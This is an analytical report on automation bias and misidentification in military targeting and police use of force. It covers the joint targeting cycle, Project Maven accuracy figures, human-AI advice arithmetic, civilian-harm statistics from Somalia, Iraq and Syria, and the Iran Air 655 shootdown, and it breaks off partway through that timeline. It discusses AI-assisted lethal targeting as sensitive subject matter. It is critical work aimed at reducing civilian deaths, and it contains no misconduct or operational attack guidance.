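# Automation bias and human error behind civilian deaths in military and police use of force

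## How decisions to use force are made and where judgement goes wrong

Soldiers and police officers sometimes kill civilians they have mistaken for a threat. The person who fires may misread a gesture or a vehicle, or may act on wrong information from an analyst, a dispatcher or a machine. Automation bias, relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants, is one of the errors of judgement behind such deaths. It has become a pressing concern because armed forces now use decision-support systems. This software gathers data and recommends or ranks options, such as targets, for a person to decide on.

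Proponents and critics disagree about whether AI targeting software makes mistaken killings rarer or more common. Proponents expect faster data processing and pattern recognition to reduce human error, while critics cite reports from the war in Gaza. *Designing Lawful Military AI*, from Perry World House, a policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, sets out both positions and leans towards the critics because faster targeting may lead officers to rely on unverified output. Woodcock and Dorsey (2026) begin their critique in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* with the US bombing of a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026, which killed at least 157 people, 120 of them schoolchildren.

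Lewis and Ilachinski (2022), in *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, argue in detail that AI could help protect civilians. They work at CNA, a US research organisation that has analysed about 2,000 incidents of civilian harm. They propose software that would warn a crew when new people enter the target area, detect when the crew has begun to follow the wrong vehicle, or recognise a red cross on a roof. But they concede that they see no armed force seeking equipment because it protects civilians. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) is more pessimistic. It argues that armed forces use AI to plan attacks at a speed that can make precautions impossible, and that automation bias weakens the judgement that legal compliance depends on.

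The two sides are partly talking about different software. Software that warns of nearby civilians can stop or delay a strike, while software that recommends attacking a building can start one. But warning software also carries a risk, because a crew that trusts it may assume that no civilians are near when it gives no warning.

### A planned air strike, step by step

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 3-60* (2018), the US doctrine on targeting, describes a cycle of six phases that runs from the commander's objectives to the assessment after the attack. The phases overlap in practice. For a single building, the path looks roughly like this:

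1. Intelligence record. Analysts open an electronic folder on the building and store its location, its function, images and legal information there.
2. Nomination. Once the folder meets a quality standard, staff place the building on a list of candidate targets.
3. Checking. Intelligence agencies may vet the candidate, which means asking whether the building really has the function that the folder gives it. This step is optional. Commanders request it where they see a high risk of error, and the answer does not bind them.
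4. Legal review. A validation board compares the candidate with the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement, the orders that set out when a force may fire. Military lawyers advise. Staff also maintain a no-strike list of protected places such as hospitals and schools.
5. Approval. Specialists match a weapon to the target and estimate the harm to civilians nearby. The commander then approves a ranked list of targets.
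6. Strike. A unit plans the mission in detail and carries it out.
7. Assessment. Staff judge whether the attack worked and whether to repeat it.

The optional third step is the one meant to catch mistaken identity. The Joint Chiefs of Staff advise against vetting every target, since that would strain the agencies and draw effort away from the doubtful cases. This makes sense only if someone can tell in advance which cases are doubtful. Later steps do not necessarily make up for a skipped check. If a target's folder wrongly describes a family home as a headquarters, for example, the lawyer will review the strike as an attack on a headquarters.

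Software can be used at most of these points. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, find that it is used mainly from target identification onwards. It may propose a person as a target because that person's movements resemble those of known suspects. It may also help estimate civilian harm, track a target during the mission and assess the damage afterwards. Using it to set a commander's overall aims is still mostly an aspiration. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, argue from reported Israeli practice that such systems are now used in the core tasks of targeting, which are identifying, selecting and nominating targets, and that "support" is therefore too mild a word.

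Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without human intervention, but if a decision-support system labels a civilian as a fighter, harm follows only when a person accepts the label and acts on it. Because that person can prevent the harm, Blanchard and Bruun want protective measures to focus on whether users can challenge, correct or disregard the output.

### Decisions in minutes and in seconds

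Not every strike goes through the full list. US doctrine distinguishes deliberate targeting, for planned targets, from dynamic targeting, for targets that turn up during current operations. Dynamic targeting raises the same questions but leaves less time to answer them, and Lewis and Ilachinski note that such operations often lack the formal approval process. They describe a pattern from Afghanistan in which troops under fire called for air support and the air strikes continued after the danger had passed. By then the strikes were offensive, which required a more careful look at the risk to civilians, but nobody had approved them as offensive strikes.

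Software is used in these decisions to track, to filter incoming reports and to generate options, but above all to save time. The US military's main example is the Maven Smart System, which combines sensor data and helps to identify targets. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), US Central Command reportedly used it in the war against Iran to bring senior commanders information in minutes that had once taken hours or days. *Beyond Targeting*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also cites media reports that Maven was key to the campaign's high tempo. In an earlier trial of the system, about twenty people matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than two thousand during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

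The time saved could go towards checking each target again, or just as easily towards processing more targets with fewer people examining each. Blanchard and Bruun worry that attacks will follow one another before better information arrives, and that the operator's approval of recommendations will become a formality.

Some decisions to use force must be made in seconds. At checkpoints and in convoys in Iraq, US soldiers fired on drivers who seemed threatening, and such incidents caused more than 500 civilian casualties in the first half of 2005. CNA's analysts found that soldiers tended to fire at distances far greater than self-defence required. Casualties fell significantly after commanders changed the procedures, which suggests that much of the error came from how the encounters were set up, before soldiers had to judge a driver.

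A police officer who meets a possibly armed person is in a similar position. The officer has no target folder, no lawyer and usually no second opinion, and must rely on a dispatcher's account, a view of the person's hands and trained reflexes. Automation therefore tends to influence the decision before the encounter, when an alert from a gunshot sensor or a camera with object-recognition software shapes what the officer expects to find. Once the officer faces the person, nobody can check the alert.

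### The legal minimum

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, imposes three basic duties on an attacker. *"Mistakes" in War* (Hathaway and Khan, 2024) describes the first two, distinction and proportionality. Distinction obliges armed forces to tell civilians from combatants and forbids intentional attacks on civilians. Proportionality forbids an attack whose expected civilian losses would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The third duty is to take feasible precautions. Under Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, attackers must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, choose means that keep civilian harm low, and call off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian. They must also treat a person whose status is in doubt as a civilian.

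Police have narrower permission to use force than soldiers, because they may not attack anyone on sight as an enemy. In the United States, courts judge whether the force was objectively reasonable from the viewpoint of an officer on the scene, under the Supreme Court's decision in *Graham v. Connor* (1989). Other standards require force to be necessary. The United Nations' Basic Principles of 1990 allow intentional lethal force only when strictly unavoidable to protect life.

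An honest mistake can be lawful under these rules, but not every mistake is. Hathaway and Khan show that several international courts have treated recklessness as sufficient for criminal intent, although they know of no US service member who has faced criminal responsibility for the mistaken strikes they studied. Because legality depends on what a person could reasonably have known at the time, a machine's wrong label that contributes to a death may also excuse the person who relied on it, unless that person should have checked it.

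### Mistaken targets and accepted harm

In about half of the civilian casualty incidents in Afghanistan that CNA reviewed, Lewis and Ilachinski report, the force hit the people it meant to hit, but they were civilians. This explained why incidents kept rising between 2006 and 2008 even though US and international forces adopted measures to protect civilians. Those measures were based on US commanders' long-held assumption that civilians died because they happened to be near a valid target.

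Misidentification means mistaking a civilian person, vehicle or building for a military target or an armed threat. It can arise from misperception, as when a farmer digging looks like someone planting a bomb. It can also arise from misassociation, when accurate information about a real suspect is linked to the wrong person or car.

Accepted collateral harm is different because the commander has a valid target, receives an estimate that civilians nearby will probably die, and judges that the military advantage justifies their deaths. Those deaths are foreseen, even if nobody wants them. They seem to be the smaller part of the problem, because in most of the cases CNA reviewed, the people who decided to strike had not expected any civilian harm. A large group of deaths falls between the two categories. In these, the target was valid, but nobody saw the family in the back room, or a passer-by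 arrived after the estimate was made.

Estimates of how common misidentification is depend heavily on who does the counting. Hathaway and Khan examined US records of more than 1,300 alleged incidents of civilian harm from air strikes in Iraq and Syria between 2014 and 2018. Misidentification played a part in only 4 percent of the cases that the military accepted as credible. It was a major factor in 17 percent of the incidents at casualty sites that *New York Times* reporters visited, and those incidents accounted for nearly a third of civilian deaths and injuries. The gap between these figures and CNA's "about half" must come partly from differences between the wars, and probably also from record-keeping. A unit that mistook a family for fighters will tend to record the dead as fighters, and in some of these cases the unit that had ordered the strike also investigated it.

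The distinction matters because safeguards for bystanders do little for civilians who are mistaken for fighters. A precise bomb spares the neighbours but does not protect people who are themselves the mistaken target. The proportionality assessment does not protect them either, because a family that everyone takes for fighters is not counted in the estimate of civilian deaths.

### The errors and their names

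Psychologists have separate names for the biases that recur in these cases.

- Confirmation bias is seeking and reading evidence so that it fits what one already believes. An analyst who expects a bomb factory sees explosives in a pile of white bags.
- Anchoring is letting the first figure or label pull every later judgement towards it. A commander who has read "two civilians expected" revises the number too little when new footage shows a crowded street.
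- Automation bias, defined above, takes two forms. An error of commission is acting on wrong advice from a machine, as when an operator fires because the screen marks an airliner as a missile. An error of omission is failing to act or notice because the machine gave no alert, as when a crew stops looking for bystanders because the software has flagged none.
- Algorithm aversion is rejecting a machine's advice although it is at least as reliable as the alternative. A gunner overrules a correct "friendly" label from a system with a better record than the gunner's own eyesight.

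Anchoring mostly affects how much civilian harm is accepted, because that judgement involves a number. Confirmation bias affects the earlier decision about what the target is, and it can occur without a computer. Hathaway and Khan describe a case from November 2016, when a US special operations task force was looking for an explosives factory north of Raqqa, in Syria. Its operators mistook white bags in a walled compound for ammonium nitrate and struck a truck as it drove out. The blast seemed to set off further explosions, which the operators took as proof that the truck carried explosives, so they sought and won approval to strike three buildings. A later review found no ammonium nitrate and no secondary explosions; a nearby building had reflected the blast. The compound was more likely a cotton gin, and the military conceded that two civilians had died.

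Before a strike on two homes in Mosul killed four civilians in September 2015, even missing evidence counted in favour of the theory that Islamic State was using the site. Observers saw up to seven men outside and a gate that opened for arriving cars, but no weapons. According to the later review, Islamic State fighters tended to keep their weapons out of sight, so the absence of weapons would not have seemed unusual. On that reasoning, hardly anything visible from the air could have shown that the house was civilian.

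### The 1999 flight experiment

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports the founding laboratory study of automation bias. Eighty students performed a simple simulated flying task. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, and pressed buttons when any of four gauges entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half had only the instruments, and the other half also had a computer aid that announced events and told them what to do. The experimenters told the aided group that the gauges were always right but the aid could be wrong.

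Each student faced 100 events. The aid gave correct prompts on 88, stayed silent on six and gave a wrong instruction on six. Skitka, in *Automation*, a final report to NASA, gives the average number of correct responses:

| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 with a correct prompt | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 with no prompt | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 with a wrong prompt | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

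(The 6.0 follows from the totals, since students without an aid received no false prompts.) Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) reports that aided students missed 41 percent of the events for which the computer gave no prompt, compared with 3 percent for students without an aid. Aided students also obeyed 65 percent of the false prompts, although reliable gauges showed the prompts were wrong. Only one aided student ignored all six false prompts.

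In the study by Skitka and colleagues, students with the aid did better over the whole task than those without it, by five events in a hundred, because the aid was seldom wrong. The abstract reports that the unaided students outperformed the aided ones, but this is true only of the events on which the aid failed. The overall balance would shift with the relative accuracy of person and machine. The study supports both sides of the dispute over targeting, because the aid reduced the total number of errors but produced a new kind that hardly occurred without it.

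The students underestimated the aid's reliability, guessing about 82 percent when the true figure was 94 percent. Those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the task tended to make more errors, which suggests that people can rely on a machine they do not especially trust.

Trained pilots did no better than the students in a related simulation that Aviation Today describes. Virtually all of them shut down an engine after a false fire warning, although they said afterwards that the warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. In a follow-up with 144 students, Skitka found that two-person crews made as many errors as people working alone, which casts doubt on procedures that rely on a second person's approval. Explicitly teaching people about the two kinds of error reduced the number of wrong prompts they followed from 3.8 to 2.6 out of six, but did not change errors of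 omission.

The gauges in the experiment were always correct, so anyone who followed a false prompt from the aid was plainly relying on it too much. Targeting cells in war often have no such instrument, and a person who follows a good system when it happens to be wrong has not necessarily shown any bias.

A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with a machine that was constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. If so, a better system would make fewer mistakes, but its users would catch a smaller share of them. Researchers now also study algorithm aversion, because a person who ignores a machine's good advice can kill by mistake too. Most of this evidence comes from civilian settings such as aviation and medicine, and behavioural research on soldiers remains limited.

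## When a machine's advice lowers the error rate and when it raises it

A machine's advice can correct a person's mistake or lead them to give up a correct judgement. Which happens more often depends on how accurate the person and the machine are, and on how the person reacts when the advice contradicts their own judgement.

Suppose an analyst looks at pictures of vehicles and classes each one as military or civilian. A machine then labels the same vehicle, and the analyst may change the answer. Three numbers describe the situation:

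- *h* is the analyst's accuracy without help.
- *m* is the machine's accuracy.
- *s* is the switching rate, which is how often the analyst changes a first judgement when the advice contradicts it.

### When people switch blindly

Assume that the analyst cannot tell good advice from bad, and so switches equally often whether the advice is right or wrong. The final accuracy follows in four steps:

1. The advice matters only when analyst and machine disagree. Because there are just two possible answers, one of them must then be right.
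2. Let *G* be the share of all cases in which only the machine is right, and *L* the share in which only the analyst is right. Switching corrects *s* × *G* of the cases and spoils *s* × *L*.
3. The final accuracy is therefore *h* + *s*(*G* − *L*).
4. Cases in which both are right add equally to *h* and to *m*, so they cancel out in the difference between the two. That leaves *m* − *h* = *G* − *L*.

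Putting the last two steps together gives:

**final accuracy = *h* + *s*(*m* − *h*)**

Advice helps a blind switcher only when *m* exceeds *h*. Take an analyst who is right 84 percent of the time and switches in half of all disagreements:

| Machine accuracy | Calculation | Final accuracy | Errors per 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| No machine | – | 0.84 | 160 |
| 0.60 | 0.84 + 0.5 × (0.60 − 0.84) | 0.72 | 280 |
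| 0.95 | 0.84 + 0.5 × (0.95 − 0.84) | 0.895 | 105 |

The weak machine adds 120 errors and the strong one removes 55. But the strong machine would have made only 50 errors on its own, so an analyst who rejects half of its corrections loses half of the possible gain. An analyst who switches blindly always has an error rate between *h* and *m*, so never does better than the lower of the two. The switching rate of one half is illustrative, and experimenters have since measured real rates among volunteers and cadets.

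### Accuracy figures for Project Maven

Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that led to the Maven Smart System, trained software to recognise objects in drone and satellite images. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers correctly identified a tank 84 percent of the time, while Maven was right about 60 percent of the time, and only 30 percent in snow. At those rates, an analyst who always accepted Maven's answer would have made more mistakes than one who ignored it.

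Other early figures vary widely. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* cites an accuracy of about 80 percent for people, vehicles and types of building, a week after combat trials began in the Middle East. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) relays much lower figures for the first models from Katrina Manson's book on the programme, with detection accuracy below 30 percent in new terrain with uncertain conditions, and at times below 10 percent. Both accounts could be right if accuracy depended heavily on terrain and weather, in which case a single value of *m* means little.

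All these figures are out of date. Image recognition has improved a great deal since, and even the numbers published in 2026 describe the first generation of the software. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports how widely the Pentagon has deployed the system. Without a current accuracy figure for the tasks its users do, outsiders cannot tell whether *m* exceeds *h*.

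The formula also assumes that the analyst judges before seeing the advice, which may not be how people use the software. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes a 2020 exercise in which the program scanned satellite images, picked out a decommissioned tank and prompted soldiers to confirm the choice. The system then sent a message to a rocket launcher. Someone who only confirms the program's choice may never form a judgement of their own, and may check less well than *h* suggests.

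### When people can tell good advice from bad

People who switch selectively can gain even from a machine that is weaker than they are. Suppose the analyst follows right advice in 80 percent of disagreements and wrong advice in 10 percent. The result now depends on how often each kind of disagreement occurs. If the errors are independent, meaning that the analyst is no more likely to be wrong when the machine is wrong, multiplying the two accuracies gives the answer. For 1,000 vehicles, with *h* = 0.84 and *m* = 0.60:

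| | Machine right | Machine wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst right | 504 | 336 |
| Analyst wrong | 96 | 64 |

The analyst follows the machine's correct advice in 80 percent of the 96 cases where only the machine is right, which corrects about 77 errors. The analyst also follows its wrong advice in 10 percent of the 336 cases where only the analyst was right, which adds about 34 errors. The analyst's correct answers rise from 840 to about 883, an accuracy of 0.88.

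The weak machine gives the analyst 3.5 chances to go wrong for every chance to improve. To make fewer errors with it than alone, the analyst must follow right advice more than 3.5 times as readily as wrong advice, which takes real skill. A machine that is right 95 percent of the time gives 152 chances to improve and only 42 to go wrong, so even an analyst who followed wrong advice three times as readily as right advice would make slightly fewer errors.

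It is harder for a person advised by a machine to outperform both the unaided person and the machine. In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) prove that people who keep their answer when the machine agrees with it achieve this if and only if two conditions hold. The machine must be right more often than not when the person gives way to it, and the person must be right more often than not when overruling the machine.

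They tested the theory on seven medical studies in which doctors made a diagnosis, saw the output of a real or simulated AI system, and then decided. The last two columns below follow from their counts of disagreements:

| Task | Doctors alone | Machine alone | Doctors with machine | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 16% | 9% |
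| Heart traces | 59% | 70% | 66% | 41% | 14% |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 81% | 10% |
| Bleeding risk in the bowel | 73% | 83% | 78% | 37% | 15% |
| Small-bowel lesions | 78% | 81% | 80% | 34% | 15% |
| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 34% | 22% |
| Colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 77% | 36% |

The doctors who read spinal X-rays switched at almost exactly the rates in the worked example, and their accuracy rose nine points. In all seven studies, doctors followed right advice more often than wrong advice, so it is too pessimistic to assume blind switching, at least for experts. But with advice, they outperformed the machine only in the three studies where they were already more accurate than the machine without it.

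Campagner and colleagues call the other four cases a "dominance trap", in which a strong machine discourages people from correcting it. But by their own counts, doctors in the knee study overruled the machine in 440 of 507 disagreements and were right in only 202 of those 440. The doctors lost accuracy by keeping their own wrong answers, which is closer to algorithm aversion than to automation bias.

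A machine can help people tell its good advice from its bad by reporting how sure it is. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) describes an experiment with several AI advisers, all of them right 66 percent of the time, and reports larger gains from those whose confidence separated their right answers from their wrong ones. This fails when the machine is confidently wrong. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, found that their model was about equally confident in its right and wrong answers, so sending the doubtful cases to people raised accuracy only from 68.9 to 69.3 percent. The model was wrong and the people right on just 8.9 percent of the items. Where assistance did help, it was mainly because people adopted the model's correct suggestions, as they seldom caught its errors.

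### When person and machine make the same mistakes

A weak machine's advice helps when its errors are independent of the analyst's, but in targeting they often make the same errors. The analyst and the program may study the same blurred video and draw on the same database. If an old entry lists a clinic as a barracks, the program labels it a barracks and the analyst reads the same description in the file. The school in Minab had stood inside a military compound until a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016, according to satellite analysis cited in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026).

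In the extreme case, the 60 percent machine is wrong about every vehicle that the analyst gets wrong, so its advice cannot correct any of the analyst's errors. Its advice still contradicts the analyst's answer in 240 cases and is wrong in all of them. An analyst who switches to the machine's answer in a tenth of those cases loses 24 correct answers. The same selective switching that raised accuracy to 0.88 now lowers it to about 0.82.

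Agreement between analyst and machine is also weaker evidence when they make the same errors. With a 95 percent accurate machine and independent errors, they agree on 806 of 1,000 vehicles and are both wrong about 8 of those, or 1 percent. If the machine's 50 errors all fall among the analyst's 160, they agree on 890 vehicles and are both wrong about 50 of those, or nearly 6 percent. The commander sees two matching labels in either case. When a drone crew, an analyst and a program all rely on one mistaken report, their agreement does not independently confirm it.

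People seem to be bad at allowing for the overlap between a machine's advice and their own judgment. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a study by Agarwal and colleagues in which radiologists treated an AI prediction as if it were independent of their own reading, and also gave it too little weight. Access to the predictions did not improve their average performance. A useful check on a target needs a different source of information, such as a new image or a call to someone who knows the street, because a second person with the same file adds much less.

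### What experiments with people and AI have found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the largest review of the question up to 2024, covered 370 comparisons from 106 experiments, few of which resembled warfare. It used Hedges' *g*, which expresses the difference between two average scores in units of the scores' standard deviation. By convention, a value of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

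| Comparison | Hedges' *g* |
|---|---|
| Person with AI against person alone | +0.64 |
| Person with AI against the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where the person was better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better than the person | −0.54 |

People usually did better with AI advice than without it, but a person and an AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The losses came mainly from tasks that required choosing between fixed options. Classifying a vehicle as military or civilian is a task of this kind.

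Two tasks from one of the experiments show why it matters whether the person or the AI is more accurate. The AI was right 73 percent of the time on both. On fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55 percent and people with AI 69 percent. People would get the same score by switching to the AI's answer blindly, without judging whether it was right, in about 78 percent of disagreements. On pictures of birds, people alone scored 81 percent and people with AI 90 percent, which blind switching cannot produce. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine.

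If so, the people who most need good advice are least able to recognise it. The same mediocre software might help an experienced analyst and mislead a novice.

The results behind these averages varied widely between experiments, and the studies ended in mid-2023. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on human oversight of AI, notes that the overall loss disappeared when the reviewers looked only at experiments from 2022 and 2023. People may have been learning to work with AI, or the tools may have improved.

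A later test did not confirm this. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) is a review of research on generative AI that AI agents carry out and update. By October 2026 it held 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53. They did worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.35, or by 0.20 without the outlying experiments. Only 171 comparisons measured the AI alone, so this second result rests on far less evidence. Results were better when person and machine handled different parts of the work, although the data do not show that this division caused the improvement.

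*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human--AI synergy* (2025) raises the possibility that the losses arise partly from how researchers design experiments on collaboration, because people need experience and feedback to decide well. Soldiers who select targets have experience, but their feedback can be poor. If a unit kills civilians and records them as fighters, it will conclude that the advice was right.

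### Reliable machines and careless users

Lyell and Coiera found more automation-bias errors with constantly accurate machines. A user who never sees a machine fail has no reason to keep checking it. The errors could arise because the accuracy was high or because it was constant. Kahn and colleagues attribute them to the high accuracy, and see the problem as mainly one of human factors and training.

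An analyst can become more biased towards a machine's advice and still make fewer mistakes if the machine is more accurate. Suppose an analyst who is right 84 percent of the time unaided (*h* = 0.84) follows 30 percent of the wrong advice from a machine that is right 90 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, the wrong advice turns about 25 correct judgements into mistakes in every 1,000 cases. If a new machine is right 98 percent of the time, and the analyst stops checking and follows 90 percent of its wrong advice, that number falls to about 15, although the analyst catches far fewer of the machine's errors.

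If the better machine is used on terrain where its accuracy falls to 60 percent, and the analyst trusts it as much as before, its advice turns about 302 correct judgements per 1,000 into errors, compared with about 101 for the warier analyst. A force would create this situation if it trained its staff on easy cases at home and then used the software in a new war.

### Why accuracy is not the same as civilian harm

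An accuracy rate counts all errors equally. For civilians the dangerous error is the false positive, in which the machine labels a civilian person or object as a target. Missing a military target does not put a civilian on the target list, though it may lead to deaths elsewhere.

The number of false positives on the list depends on the base rate, the share of candidates that really are military. Suppose software screens 1,000 vehicles, of which 100 are military. It flags 90 percent of the military vehicles (its sensitivity) and clears 95 percent of the civilian ones (its specificity).

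| | Flagged as target | Cleared |
|---|---|---|
| 100 military vehicles | 90 | 10 |
| 900 civilian vehicles | 45 | 855 |

The software classifies 945 of the 1,000 vehicles correctly, but 45 of the 135 it flags as military, or one in three, are civilian. Civilian vehicles far outnumber military ones, so even a small error rate among them produces many false positives. If half of the 1,000 vehicles were military, the same software would flag 450 military vehicles and 25 civilian ones, so only about one in 19 of those flagged would be civilian. Its flags may therefore be much less reliable in a city, where most vehicles are civilian, than against an armoured column.

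Two equally accurate programs can also pose very different levels of danger. A more cautious program might flag only 50 of the 100 military vehicles and 5 of the 900 civilian ones. It would also classify 945 vehicles correctly, but with a ninth as many false positives. Any published error rate, including the one reported for Israel's Lavender system, is hard to interpret unless the reader knows whether it is a share of everyone screened or only of those flagged.

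Human review can reduce the harm if it brings in new information. If reviewers catch 80 percent of the 45 civilian vehicles and wrongly reject 10 percent of the 90 military ones, the list shrinks to 81 military and 9 civilian vehicles. If they look for a few seconds at the same image the machine used, most of the 45 civilian vehicles may stay on the list.

Software can also correctly identify a van without establishing whether the people inside are farm workers. In October 2019, US special forces were raiding the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha. According to Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, Maven detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed two men and tore off the arm of a third, who said they were labourers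 on their way home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim.

If his account is true, the software made no error by the usual measure, since there was a vehicle. Better detection gave the commander, who was in the middle of a raid, one more object to judge, and he misjudged it. People who rely on their own eyes miss many civilian vehicles, which protects the drivers.

### More strikes at a lower error rate

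Better accuracy can still come with more deaths if the number of strikes grows by a larger factor than the error rate falls. A force that makes 50 strikes with an error rate of 10 percent hits 5 wrong targets. If software halves the error rate to 5 percent and allows 500 strikes, the force hits 25. The error rate would have to fall to 1 percent to keep the number at 5.

The US system has grown at a similar pace. GZERO Media (2026) summarises Manson's reporting that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before the military added large language models, and 5,000 afterwards. These figures count targets processed, not strikes, but staff must still look at each target. Ten reviewers working eight hours each could give nearly five minutes to each of 1,000 targets, but less than one minute to each of 5,000. Manson describes an artillery targeter who was sceptical at first but ended up clicking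 "accept, accept, accept" with little idea why the machine had flagged each target. More volume can therefore raise the error rate as well as the number of errors.

Somalia offers a rough real-world comparison. Maven's software reached a US base there in December 2017, as Shabibi recounts in *Maven's dawn* (2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars. Airwars counted alleged US strikes and the minimum number of civilians killed in the two years on either side of that date, and Bot Mutiny gives the totals:

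| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes reported to have harmed civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

If deaths per strike had stayed the same, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. So roughly 35 of the 54 additional deaths correspond to the growth in strikes, and about 19 to the rise in deaths per strike.

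None of this shows that Maven caused the rise. Shortly before the software arrived, President Trump had declared part of Somalia an area of active hostilities, which loosened a rule requiring near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. Either change could explain more strikes and more deaths per strike, and the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. Palantir, which makes the Maven Smart System, told the reporters that its technology was critical to protecting civilians, but the Somalia figures show no such benefit and weigh against the promise of fewer deaths.

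### When every target is lawful

Faster target production could increase civilian deaths even if the software never made a mistake. Yahli Shereshevsky and Yuval Shany, Israeli scholars of international law, base this argument on the difference between what the law permits and what armies can do (Shereshevsky, 2026, *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*).

International humanitarian law never requires a force to attack a lawful target, and armies have attacked far fewer targets than the law allows. Sometimes they held back for moral or practical reasons, and often they could not find more targets. Software removes the limit on finding them. In Shereshevsky's illustration, human analysts might identify 100 lawful targets in a year, while an AI system could generate 50 in a day, or more than 18,000 a year.

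Every attack on a target from such a list could satisfy the rule of proportionality, because the rule applies to each attack separately. If a commander accepts one expected civilian death per strike as proportionate, 100 strikes would be expected to kill 100 civilians and 1,000 strikes 1,000, but the assessment of each strike would be the same. Better identification of targets would not prevent these deaths, because the commander foresees and accepts them.

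In a small campaign, aircraft, munitions or commanders' time may limit the number of strikes more than the supply of targets does. A longer target list then lets a commander choose the targets with the strongest evidence and the fewest civilians nearby. In a large campaign, the extra targets seem to become extra strikes. Kahn and colleagues regard decision-support systems as a key part of how the United States attacked thousands of Iranian targets in a short time. Supporters could answer that a faster campaign may end sooner and kill fewer people overall, which a count of deaths per month would not show.

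Shereshevsky concedes that the argument is theoretical and has no data behind it. He also leaves open whether armies in a bitter urban war would destroy much less without the software, or would attack as many targets as their staff could find. He expects the software to do most damage where hatred of the enemy has already removed the moral and practical reasons for holding back, because the slower pace of finding targets without it may then be the only restraint left.

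He and Shany propose stricter proportionality rules for strikes that rely on such systems. The law could presume a strike illegal once expected civilian harm passes a fixed threshold, or could allow these strikes only against high-value targets. States would have to agree on what counts as high value. A fixed threshold would reward a defender for placing fighters among civilians, since a strike on a target with enough civilians around it would be presumed illegal.

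## Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988 and the Patriot shootdowns of 2003

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, Iran Air Flight 655, although the ship's computer held accurate data on its altitude. In 2003, US Army units with the Patriot air defence system shot down two friendly aircraft after the Patriot computers had wrongly reported incoming missiles. The official inquiries give stronger support to the claim that the soldiers trusted their computers too much than to the claim that the sailors trusted theirs too little. They trace much of the error in both cases to screens, standing orders and training.

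### The last seven minutes of Flight 655

The fullest source is the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty. His team reconstructed the flight from the tapes of Aegis, the ship's combined radar and command system, which recorded the sensor data and many of the crew's button presses. The US military was investigating its own ship, and the team did not have the airliner's flight recorder.

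The crew had reasons to expect an attack. Iran and Iraq were at war, and an Iraqi aircraft had hit the frigate USS Stark by mistake the year before. Iran had just moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, an airport that military and civil aircraft shared, and intelligence reports warned of trouble over the 4 July weekend. That morning Iranian gunboats fired on the ship's helicopter. The Vincennes was in a gun battle with them, which took it into Iranian waters, when the airliner took off. In local time, events ran as follows:

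- 10:17. The radar picks up the aircraft 47 nautical miles away. An operator enters it as "unknown assumed enemy", as a standing order requires for every aircraft coming from Iran. Flight 655 is 27 minutes late and matches no departure time in the airline schedule.
- 10:20. The identification supervisor sees a military transponder code that the crew associates with Iranian F-14s, and announces a possible F-14. Another operator attaches that label to the aircraft's symbol on the large screens.
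- 10:21. The ship tells headquarters that it will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns away. Headquarters agrees but wants a warning first. An officer jumps up and says that this could be a commercial flight, and the captain, Will Rogers, raises a hand to show that he has heard.
- 10:22. The aircraft passes the 20-mile mark without answering. Rogers holds fire, because the ship has detected no radar signals from it that would confirm a fighter.
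- 10:23. At about 15 miles, the tactical information coordinator starts to report that the aircraft is descending. Aegis has it above 11,000 feet and climbing.
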